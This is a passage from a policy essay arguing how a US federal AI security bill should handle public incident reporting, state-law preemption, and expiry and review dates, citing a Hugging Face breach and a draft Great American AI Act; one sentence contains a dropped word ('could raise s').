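Public incident reports would probably do the most to raise the chance that Congress later widens a narrow security law. Lawmakers have cited the Hugging Face breach in support of several bills, and Congress will have less reason to widen the law if the next company does not disclose a similar failure. Banks asked which incidents companies should have to report to the government immediately. A bill could require those reports, followed by a public version once the company has fixed the flaw, with details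 that would help an attacker removed.

The bill should not override state law, and it should include a clause that expressly allows states to set stricter rules. Without that clause, companies could argue in court that a federal security scheme implicitly overrides state rules. If the bill cannot pass without preemption, it should preempt only the state duties that the federal law actually replaces. A bill that requires tests for hacking would then have no effect on a state's rules about loss of control or children's safety.

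Expiry and review dates force Congress to return to the subject, which could raise s, but an expiry date can also end a useful law by accident, as it did with the chemical plant rules. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would extend the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Nine years is a long time for an AI rule to go without review. Fiefia objected even to three years of preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A better design would keep the safety duties in force indefinitely, require a public review every year or two of which dangers they miss, and put the expiry date on any preemption clause. Companies that wanted to keep the preemption would then have a reason to help renew the law, and states would regain their powers if Congress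 did nothing.
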